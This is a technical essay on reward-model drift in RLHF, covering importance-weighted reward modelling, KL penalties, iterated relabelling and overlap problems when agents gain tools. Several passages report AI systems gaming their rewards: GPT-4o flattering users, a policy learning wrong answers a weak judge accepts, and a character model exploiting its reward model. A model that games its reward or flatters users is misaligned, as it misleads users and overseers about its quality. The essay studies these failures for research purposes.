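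A product can also follow this pattern because its reward model predicts the wrong thing. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and rolled back three days later because the model validated nearly anything users told it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Users may have given flattering replies a thumbs-up, so the reward model could have been predicting clicks correctly. If clicks were the wrong thing to predict, more overlap would not have helped.

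Drift does not always make a reward less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with known answers. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was right. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the gap showed no sign of widening. This was a short run, and questions with known answers may be an easier case than judging birthday messages.

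### The best-fitting reward model changes with the policy

The odd birthday message is a problem of too few labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a problem that remains with unlimited labels. Write π₁ for the starting policy and πᵢ for the policy after some training. The average loss of a reward model with parameters θ depends on which of them writes the pairs. With ever more labels on the starting policy's replies, training approaches θ°, the parameters that minimise the loss under π₁. To train πᵢ further, one would want θ*, the parameters that minimise the loss under πᵢ. By definition,

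$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

where the superscript on the loss names the policy that writes the pairs.

Suppose people prefer longer birthday messages up to 100 words, and shorter ones beyond that. A crude reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. If the labelled messages run from 20 to 80 words, the best fit adds points for each word. If the policy now writes messages of 150 to 200 words, the best fit for those messages would subtract points for each word. More labels on short messages would not correct the sign. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama call the standard estimate inconsistent for this reason, and the policy updates that use it have the same problem.

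The argument needs the reward model to be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement everywhere. To see why, let θᴴ be parameters that do reproduce it. The extra loss of any other reward model is then

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta^{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta)\big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

where *p*_H is the real chance that people prefer the first reply of a pair and *p*_θ is the predicted one. This holds for any policy, so θᴴ is a best fit under all of them. If π₁ also gives every reply a positive probability, a reward model that fits perfectly under π₁ has to match human judgement on every pair, and it is still a best fit under πᵢ. The inconsistency has vanished. Both conditions matter, because without full support a reward model could match people on every pair that π₁ writes and be wrong about the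 rest.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama openly assume that the reward model is misspecified, which is reasonable because no neural network is likely to represent human judgement exactly. But nobody knows how large the misspecification is in a reward model with billions of parameters. If it is small, most of the errors come from having too few labels of the right kind, which is a practical failure of overlap, and correcting for misspecification would help little.

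### Reweighting the old labels

Their correction, off-policy corrected reward modelling, is importance weighting. It multiplies the loss of each labelled pair by the density ratio

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and the label would also appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but they cancel as long as neither has changed. On average, the weighted loss under π₁ equals the ordinary loss under πᵢ, so with enough labels the weighted fit approaches θ* without any new replies or judgements. In the example with message lengths, this would work only if the labelled messages also included a few as long as the new ones. Those few would then receive nearly all the weight, and the sign would flip.

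A theorem in the paper bounds the remaining error for a finite number of labels. The bound is proportional to *W*, the largest possible weight. If each reply has moved by 10 nats, the average of log *w* under the new policy is 20, so *W* is at least *e*²⁰, or 485 million, and the bound says nothing useful about the 278,496 pairs in the summarisation experiments. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama therefore damp the weights heavily:

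$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9, \quad \eta = 0.001.$$

Training then runs in stages, starting with an ordinary run of 100,000 samples. Each later stage begins by retraining the reward model on the original labels with the new weights, making the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and resetting the parts of the algorithm that had adapted to the old reward model.

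They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot tasks, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. The figures below are win rates against a reference answer. The baseline uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except with Pythia 6.9B, where both the baseline and the new method use GRPO, a related algorithm.

| Model and task | Baseline | Two stages | Three stages |
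|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat the baseline every time, though by only a few points on the chatbot tasks. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate of a Pythia 1B model on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Only the first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points; the other rows each report a single run. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since a later paper with the same first author reports 68.5% for the same model on the same task, using GRPO with a tuned KL penalty.

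### How much of the gain comes from the correction

With α at 0.9, the fraction inside the brackets cannot exceed 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023. A pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write therefore gets at most 0.23% extra weight, and a pair that has become *e*¹⁰⁰ times less likely still keeps 90% of its weight. Retraining with these weights is close to retraining on the same labels with equal weights.

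Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama compare the exponent of 0.001 to taking a geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For two replies of 106 tokens each, that mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, so their weights are even flatter. With two stages, win rates were 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. These win rates show no trend, although the log weights grow thirtyfold across this range and one would expect a trend if reweighting produced most of the gain over PPO.

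An ablation, in which they switched on parts of the method separately, points to the moved KL reference. These are single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the algorithm's internal state | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

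Moving the reference alone gains 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the full method with two stages and 12.1 with three. The 1.1-point difference with two stages is well within the variation between runs. The 4.2-point difference with three stages is harder to attribute to that variation, but it need not come from the weights. A retrained reward model will make somewhat different mistakes from the old one, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old mistakes loses part of its advantage. The paper doesn't report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would separate the two explanations.

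*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) later tested the moved reference alone, with no reweighting and no retraining of the reward model. Moving the reference raised Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. This was more than the full three-stage method had achieved in the earlier paper, though the later work used a different algorithm and a tuned penalty. Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B also improved, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not. Results on a chatbot dataset were mixed, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 52.8% to 49.2%.

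Moving the reference cannot restore overlap, because it adds no labels and lets the policy move further from the labelled replies. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after *k* stages is proportional to π₁ exp(*kr*/β), the same as after a single stage with a penalty *k* times weaker. Yet weakening the penalty, whether from the start or gradually during training, did not match the results of moving the reference in the experiments, so how the policy reaches the optimum seems to matter. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the policy's current replies fell during the later part of each stage. The reward model had not changed, but training had moved the policy to replies that it scored more accurately.

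Their explanation is that long training settles the policy where small changes to it barely affect the reward, and that narrow peaks in the reward are more likely to be errors. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which obviously describes text. They also warn that a reward model could be wrong over a broad, flat region. A different explanation comes from training on answers that a program can check, which involves no reward model or labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the penalty for distance from a fixed reference eventually outweighs the reward in that setting and training stalls, so a method called ProRL moves the reference to restart progress.

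These results are weak evidence that importance weighting repairs lost overlap in language models. The clearest evidence comes from a toy experiment in the 2025 paper, which used two-dimensional actions, undamped weights and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was severely misspecified and the ratios were manageable. Three stages brought the policy close to the optimum, while PPO stagnated.

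### The KL penalty as a narrower question

A KL penalty against the starting policy changes the goal from finding the best policy overall to finding the best one near the policy whose replies people labelled, where the labels can still be informative. Epidemiologists similarly narrow their question when overlap is missing.

How near depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out for a pessimistic case in which the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so that labels reveal nothing about unlabelled replies. With *M* comparisons, a divergence of at most *K* nats and a probability *p* that a given reply suits a given prompt, the expected gain in quality is at most

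$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term is there because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* replies. At best, the policy picks the best suitable reply among them, and the expected maximum of *m* normal draws grows like √(2 log *m*). Once *K* passes log(1 + 2*pM*), further divergence cannot raise this limit. With ten times as many comparisons, that threshold on *K* rises by only about 2.3 nats.

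The predicted dependence on *M* fitted well, even though real replies are not independent. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest reward model, peak quality followed the square root of log *M* with an *R*² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of *M*. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an *R*² of 0.990. They have not yet tested the law with human labels or with reinforcement learning.

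The penalty is an imprecise way to enforce such a limit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that it bounds how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty also applies to an average, so a rare kind of reply can become much more common without raising it much. If the reference policy writes the odd birthday message once in 1,000 replies, a new policy can write it once in ten with a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats.

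In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a penalised run stopped moving sooner, although they caution that this may be sensitive to the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against a flawed judge and found similar reward hacking at all of them.

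The penalty also excludes good replies that the reference policy rarely wrote. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a kind of message that the reference policy writes once in a million replies must score 1.4 points higher than the others to make up half of the new policy's replies. With a weight of 0.5, it must score 6.9 points higher. The required lead is the same whether it is genuine or an error. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that in one setting where training was already suppressing wrong answers, a penalty weight of 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it held the policy to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers.

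Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how reliable the reward remains as the policy moves away from its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school maths problems, with and without the penalty. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and left the larger one's almost unchanged. When a weak language model judged the answers, the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2% and the larger one's from 1.9% to 55.5%, because without it the larger model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Among developers of large models, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi K2 team kept it to stabilise training.

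## What new labels restore between training rounds

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the replies that people have labelled. Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's replies. If the company asks people in February to compare the February model's replies, it learns how they judge the very warm birthday messages that the January model hardly wrote. Repeating this cycle, which is called iterated RLHF, restores much of the overlap that policy drift removes. But people can only label replies from a policy that already exists, and the company then uses the resulting reward model to train the next policy.

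### The one-round lag

Call the starting policy π₀. Round *k* of iterated RLHF has four steps:

1. The latest policy, π₍ₖ₋₁₎, writes two responses to each of a set of prompts, and labellers pick the better one.
2. Developers add the new comparisons to those from earlier rounds, or replace the old ones.
3. They fit a reward model, *R*ₖ, to the resulting dataset.
4. They train a policy against *R*ₖ, starting from π₍ₖ₋₁₎, from π₀ or from something in between. The result is πₖ.

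The newest labels are for replies from π₍ₖ₋₁₎, but step 4 uses *R*ₖ to score everything the policy writes on its way to πₖ. Nobody judges πₖ's replies until the next round, after training against *R*ₖ has ended.

Shorter rounds reduce the lag. Suppose training will move the policy 10 nats from its starting point, and the company can afford 100,000 labelled pairs. If it collects them all at the start, practically none are still effective at the end. Because divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, the policy would move only about 0.6 nats in each of four equal rounds. If the company collects 25,000 new pairs at the start of each round, up to 7,200 of them could still be effective when the round ends.

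If step 4 starts from π₍ₖ₋₁₎, overlap with the newest labels is greatest at the first update and then declines. If it starts from π₀, the policy's replies are at first unlike the newest labelled ones, then move towards them and then past them.

### Relabelling in practice

In an early account, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic reported that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of labelled replies in that range. Their best policy wrote many such replies, so they had crowdworkers compare those, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They typically did this every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement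 learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which would also make the labels repetitive, so Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots of the policy at once.

To check that the benefit of new labels did not come only from having more data, the researchers compared two policies trained on datasets of the same size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. The other had about 15,000 comparisons each from early models, best-of-*n* sampling and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This was a single pair of runs, but it shows a gain from changing which replies were labelled while keeping the number of labels fixed.

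*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta also collected labels in weekly batches for its chat models. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons over five versions of the models, and before each new round of training it had people label replies from the latest version. The paper warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it is never trained on replies from the new policy.

A more recent report from Meta has figures for this. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They retrained the reward model as each batch of labels arrived, keeping the old batches. The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators who judged the last reply in a recorded conversation:

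| Labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on the next batch was between 55.7% and 61.9%, and rose to between 72.1% and 74.2% once that batch was part of the training data. When annotators chatted with the model themselves and judged each turn, accuracy on the next batch was only 50.3% to 54.6%, close to guessing. The September model did about as badly in October as in December, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came within a month.

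Some of this jump may be memorisation. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues divided pairs from user conversations into training and test sets, and their trained reward models got only about 60% of singly labelled test pairs right. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* scored 63.2% on pairs the developers had held out from each batch. If the batches in the table included pairs the reward model had trained on, 72% would be too high a benchmark, and the lag would reduce accuracy by less than the table suggests. The batches may also have differed in their prompts and the sources of the replies.

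Version 12 is clearer evidence that overlap can run out within a round despite frequent relabelling. For successful versions, the reward model usually preferred the new version's replies to the old version's in 50% to 65% of user conversations. For version 12 this rose to 70.7%, while a reward model trained on internal test conversations preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and its breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy to where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of 60% and stay below 65%. (Engagement was their goal, so the trial does not show whether the replies were better in any other sense.)

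New labels alone may not be enough in longer chats, because each prompt includes the model's own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from older versions' conversations. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth.

### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Products change in many ways at once, so Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied training rounds in a simulation. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for testing methods that learn from feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better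 one. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (weight 0.0001). Wolf and colleagues tested it every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions, and ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

They compared several options at each step. They trained the reward model on all the labels so far, only the newest, or a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. They scored the policy with the newest reward model, a model made by averaging the parameters of all the reward models so far, or the mean or minimum of those models' scores. They started the policy from the original model, the last trained policy, or an interpolation between the two.

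In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances with all three ways of combining the labels, as long as training restarted from the original model. Pooling all the labels gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

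They also put the learned and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. Within each round, the two distributions first moved closer together and then apart. Wolf and colleagues say the later divergence began after the policy had come close to the kind of replies in that round's labels. One would expect this if training starts from π₀ and then goes past the labelled policy.

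These distances are enormous in terms of exact overlap. With 1,000 labelled pairs and a move of 50 nats, the effective number of pairs is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹. Yet the severe collapse in the first round came only after 200 nats. The reward model must have been using features that new replies shared with labelled ones, so feature overlap lasted far longer than exact text overlap.

Combining old reward models barely helped the 70-million-parameter models. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of the reward models' scores performed almost as well by the fourth round as pooling the labels. But combining them requires running several reward models during training, while pooling requires only one.

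Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original model in every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A control that sampled labels the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round. Interpolation led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. New labels can correct the reward model, but the policy may keep what it has already learned, particularly if its replies have become so alike that it rarely produces a better one to reinforce.

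Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to judge every round, drew all the prompts from one collection, and kept each response to at most 256 tokens. The experiment therefore tests whether new labels repair policy drift when tasks and judgements do not change.

### Keeping or replacing old labels

If developers keep only the newest labels, they move the region that the labels cover without widening it. In the birthday example, the January model writes a repetitive message once in 1,000 messages, and the reward model overrates it. After the first round of training, half of the messages are repetitive. Labellers reject them, and after the second round only one in a million is repetitive. If the company labels 10,000 messages from each of the three policies, it can expect 10 repetitive ones in the first batch, 5,000 in the second and 0.01 in the third. A new reward model fitted only to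 the third batch has learned nothing about repetition, so it may overrate repetitive messages again and bring them back. A reward model fitted to all three batches has about 5,010 repetitive messages to learn from.

This holds more generally. If *k* policies each contribute the same number of labels, and *p*ⱼ is the distribution of cases from policy *j*, the pooled distribution is their average. It is therefore at least *p*ⱼ/*k* for every *j*, which limits the density ratio for any new policy *q*:

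$$\frac{q(c)}{\bar p(c)} \;\le\; k\,\min_j \frac{q(c)}{p_j(c)}, \qquad \bar p(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(c).$$

In the worst case, pooling makes the ratio *k* times larger than it is for the best-matching round. The pool also has *k* times as many labels as any one round, so it contains at least as many examples of every kind of case.

*Llama 2* reports a similar problem with the replies used to train the policy. Up to and including the third version, each version was fine-tuned only on the best replies from the one before. The third version was worse at writing rhymes. The paper says that adding the best replies from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but it gives no figures.

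In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the pooled dataset was also larger, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round against 1,000 in each of the other two. The constant-size sample, which included every round, was only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons of the original model's replies, which would have shown how much the new policies' replies contributed. Bai and colleagues used equal-sized datasets, so their results are better evidence on that point.

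A theoretical result seems to support discarding old labels. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that uses only the newest batch. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative about the target. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε then grows only with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case when all labels come from the starting policy.

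But there is little to forget in their model, which assumes a known, fixed list of features whose weighted sum determines people's preferences. It also assumes that the target policy's responses still vary along every feature. Each new batch therefore contains evidence about all the weights. In the birthday example, however, the responses barely differ in how repetitive they are by the third batch. Real reward models also have to learn their features from the text.

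Pooling works only if the old labels are still correct. For Meta's character model, the December reward model matched 74.2% of the September labels, slightly more than the September reward model did, so the later batches did not conflict with the earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged.

### When successive policies stop moving

The lag would not matter if πₖ were the same as π₍ₖ₋₁₎, because labels for one would then cover the other. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of equilibrium for models whose predictions affect the data they are later used on. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces.

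Wolf and colleagues apply the definition to reward models. Let *D*(φ) be the distribution of labelled pairs from a policy trained against a reward model with parameters φ, and let ℓ be the loss on one pair. A stable reward model φ_S and a performatively optimal one φ_O satisfy

$$\phi_S = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D(\phi_S)}\big[\ell(c;\phi)\big], \qquad \phi_O = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D(\phi)}\big[\ell(c;\phi)\big].$$

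For φ_S, the parameters vary while the pairs stay fixed, as happens when developers retrain on a dataset, whereas for φ_O the pairs change along with the parameters.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that repeated retraining can settle on a model that doesn't have the lowest error. A feature *x* is either 1 or −1, the forecast chance of heads is ½ + θ*x*, and the real chance is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, so the forecast influences the coin. Refitting θ to data gathered under the previous value θₜ gives μ + εθₜ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at zero, the successive values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they converge on the stable point, 0.25, where the mean squared error is 0.1875. Setting θ to 1/3 makes the forecasts too extreme but lowers the error to 0.1833, because more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable.

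Retraining reliably reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally breaks the last condition, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy.

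A stable policy may still be a bad one. Suppose people would love a birthday poem, but the first reward model scores poems far too low. The policy almost stops writing them, so labellers never see one, and every later reward model can repeat the error. The policy may then settle on pleasant prose greetings, which the reward model scores correctly. With unlimited labels, the occasional poem would reveal the error, but with a realistic number, overlap fails in practice and more rounds do not fix it.

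Policies can also settle on too little variety. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when each round's policy supplies the next round's responses and reference. For one such method, with penalty weight β, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu(j)\,P_{ij}\Big),$$

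where *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of people who prefer response *i* to response *j*, and μ is the distribution of responses in the comparisons. Take two greetings, one of which 60% of people prefer, and set β to 0.1. One round multiplies the odds of the more popular greeting by *e*, so it rises from 50% to 73%. If the reference stays fixed, it remains at 73% in every later round. If the reference moves to the latest policy each time, the odds grow by the same factor again, and after ten rounds the greeting makes up 99.995% of replies. The policy has almost stopped moving, but 40% of people would have preferred the greeting that it no longer writes. If preferences run in a circle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, Chen and colleagues prove that the policies can keep oscillating instead. They also identify settings that guarantee stability.

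### Whether to anticipate the next policy

Iterated RLHF fits the reward model as if the responses were simply given. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, argue that this is a mistake, because the responses come from a policy that depends on the reward. Ignoring the dependence, they say, causes a distribution shift in reward learning and leads to worse policies. They propose choosing the reward by its loss on pairs from the policy that would be optimal for it:

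$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{(y_w,\,y_l)\sim \pi^*_r}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where π*ᵣ is the best policy for reward *r* under a KL penalty, and *y*_w and *y*_l are the preferred and rejected responses. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, this is a search for the performative optimum, whereas ordinary retraining looks for a stable point. The exact link between rewards and optimal policies lets them turn the problem into direct training of the policy, with an extra term for how each update changes the pairs it will write.

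Ding and colleagues expect the extra term to encourage diverse pairs and so help exploration. It could also favour pairs that are merely easy to judge, just as the optimal forecaster makes its coin more predictable. A model with a low loss on its own pairs is good at predicting which reply will be preferred, but both replies may still be bad.

On UltraFeedback prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with one version of Ding and colleagues' method beat the dataset's preferred responses 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for standard direct preference optimisation. The standard method used only a fixed dataset, while theirs also generated new responses and used the model itself to label them. They left iterative methods out of the main comparison because of the resources those methods require, so the experiment does not show that anticipating the next policy works better than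 relabelling after each round.

More recent theory suggests that simple retraining can work well. "Greedy" methods optimise the current reward estimate under a KL penalty, with no bonus for exploring uncertain replies. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total shortfall of these methods against the best KL-penalised policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers only whether the reward model ranks the best response first, and proves that the total loss from wrong choices stays bounded however many rounds there are.

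Both proofs rely on the KL penalty to guarantee overlap. If rewards lie between −*B* and *B* and the reference is always π₀, every policy's density ratio to π₀ lies between *e*^(−2*B*/β) and *e*^(2*B*/β). Any response that π₀ can generate can therefore still be sampled and labeled in later rounds, so a mistake about it can eventually be corrected. Kang also assumes that developers pool all labels, that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right, and that the best response's reward always exceeds the second-best's by some minimum margin.

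Under these assumptions, SAIL's objection is much weaker. When one of the candidates is exactly right, ignoring where the pairs came from only affects how quickly developers find it. If the reward model is misspecified, so that no candidate is exactly right, the best fit changes as the policy changes, and retraining may keep lagging behind it from round to round.

The guarantee is also much weaker than "bounded" suggests. With *B* at 1 and β at 0.1, density ratios can reach 485 million, and Kang's limit on the total loss contains a factor of *e*⁸⁰. In a small simulation with six possible responses and penalty weights between 0.33 and 1, the reward model almost always chose correctly well before round 100. Wolf and colleagues' best method pooled its labels and returned to the original model each round, much as Kang assumes. But with their penalty weight of 0.0001 and the same *B*, the bound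 on density ratios would be *e*²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so Kang's theorem cannot explain why the method worked.

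## Tools and environments absent from the labels

Kang's guarantee covers only responses that the original policy could have written, and a new tool makes other responses possible. If the company connects its assistant to a bank account in June, its labels from January to May cannot include a payment, however many training rounds it ran.

A tool lets the agent take new actions, such as paying a supplier. It also gives the agent new observations, meaning text it did not write, such as an account balance or an invoice. Either can break overlap. Importance weighting cannot correct for the new actions, and a KL penalty does not limit how unfamiliar the observations are.

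### New actions

Researchers who study recommendation systems and medical decisions know this problem from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would do. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Embedded Spaces* (2022) calls the overlap condition absolute continuity, and notes that it fails when the new rule can take an action that the old one could not. According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), existing methods cannot evaluate such actions, because the historical data contain no rewards for them.

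Suppose 30% of the agent's actions in December are payments. It often pays the wrong invoice, so people would give its payments an average score of −5, and they would give everything else an average of 1. The true average is −0.8. Importance weighting multiplies the score of each labelled action by its density ratio, but none of the labelled actions are payments. The weighted sum therefore covers only the other 70% of actions and comes to 0.7, or 1.0 after dividing by the total weight. Adding more labels that don't include payments would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

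As with the Latin birthday messages, an effective sample size computed from the labels does not reveal the gap in the labels. The weights average 0.7 here when they should average 1, which is a sign of the gap, but weights for long texts are usually so uneven that their average is unreliable.

The full-support objection also fails for tool use. To make a payment, the agent writes a line with the tool's name, an amount and a recipient, and other software carries it out. The January model could have written the same line, but it would only have appeared on a user's screen. A labeller would have judged it as an odd piece of text, because no money would have moved.

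The company can keep payments out of training until it has labels for them, so that the reward model scores only actions that people have judged, or it can assume that payments share the relevant features with labelled actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) gives conditions under which such overlap in features allows unbiased estimates even for actions missing from the records. The assumption may be reasonable when the company switches payment providers, but hardly when it adds its first payment tool.

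### New observations

An agent's episode alternates between actions and observations. If *h*ₜ is everything that happened before step *t*, and *P* is the environment's distribution over observations, the probability of an episode is

$$p(x)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

With the same requests *x* in both months, the divergence of the December episodes (*q*) from the labelled ones therefore has two parts:

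$$\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{Dec}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{Jan}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_q\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{Dec}}(\cdot \mid h_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_{\text{Jan}}(\cdot \mid h_t,a_t)\big).$$

The policy causes the first part and the environment causes the second. A KL penalty against the January model covers only the first, because training code computes it from the tokens the policy wrote. For example, *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) trains an agent that makes images step by step. The agent reads tool results as input, but the penalty applies to the tokens of its own actions.

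Developers have a good reason to leave tool outputs out of the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that including them would train the model to predict a search engine's results as if the model had chosen them. Including them in the penalty would not help with overlap either. If a tool returned an invoice, the penalty would compare how well the policy and the reference model each predicted its wording, regardless of whether any labeller had seen an invoice like it.

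Suppose the company connects the January model to an office inbox without further training. The policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero. But if no January conversation could have contained an inbox, the second part of the divergence is infinite.

The penalty does affect observations indirectly. In a fixed environment, an agent can change what it sees only by acting differently, so a policy that acts much like the reference will also see much the same things. If training makes the agent open the payroll folder far more often than the reference model would in the same office, the penalty rises. But this keeps the agent close to how the January model handles an inbox, and nobody has judged that behavior.

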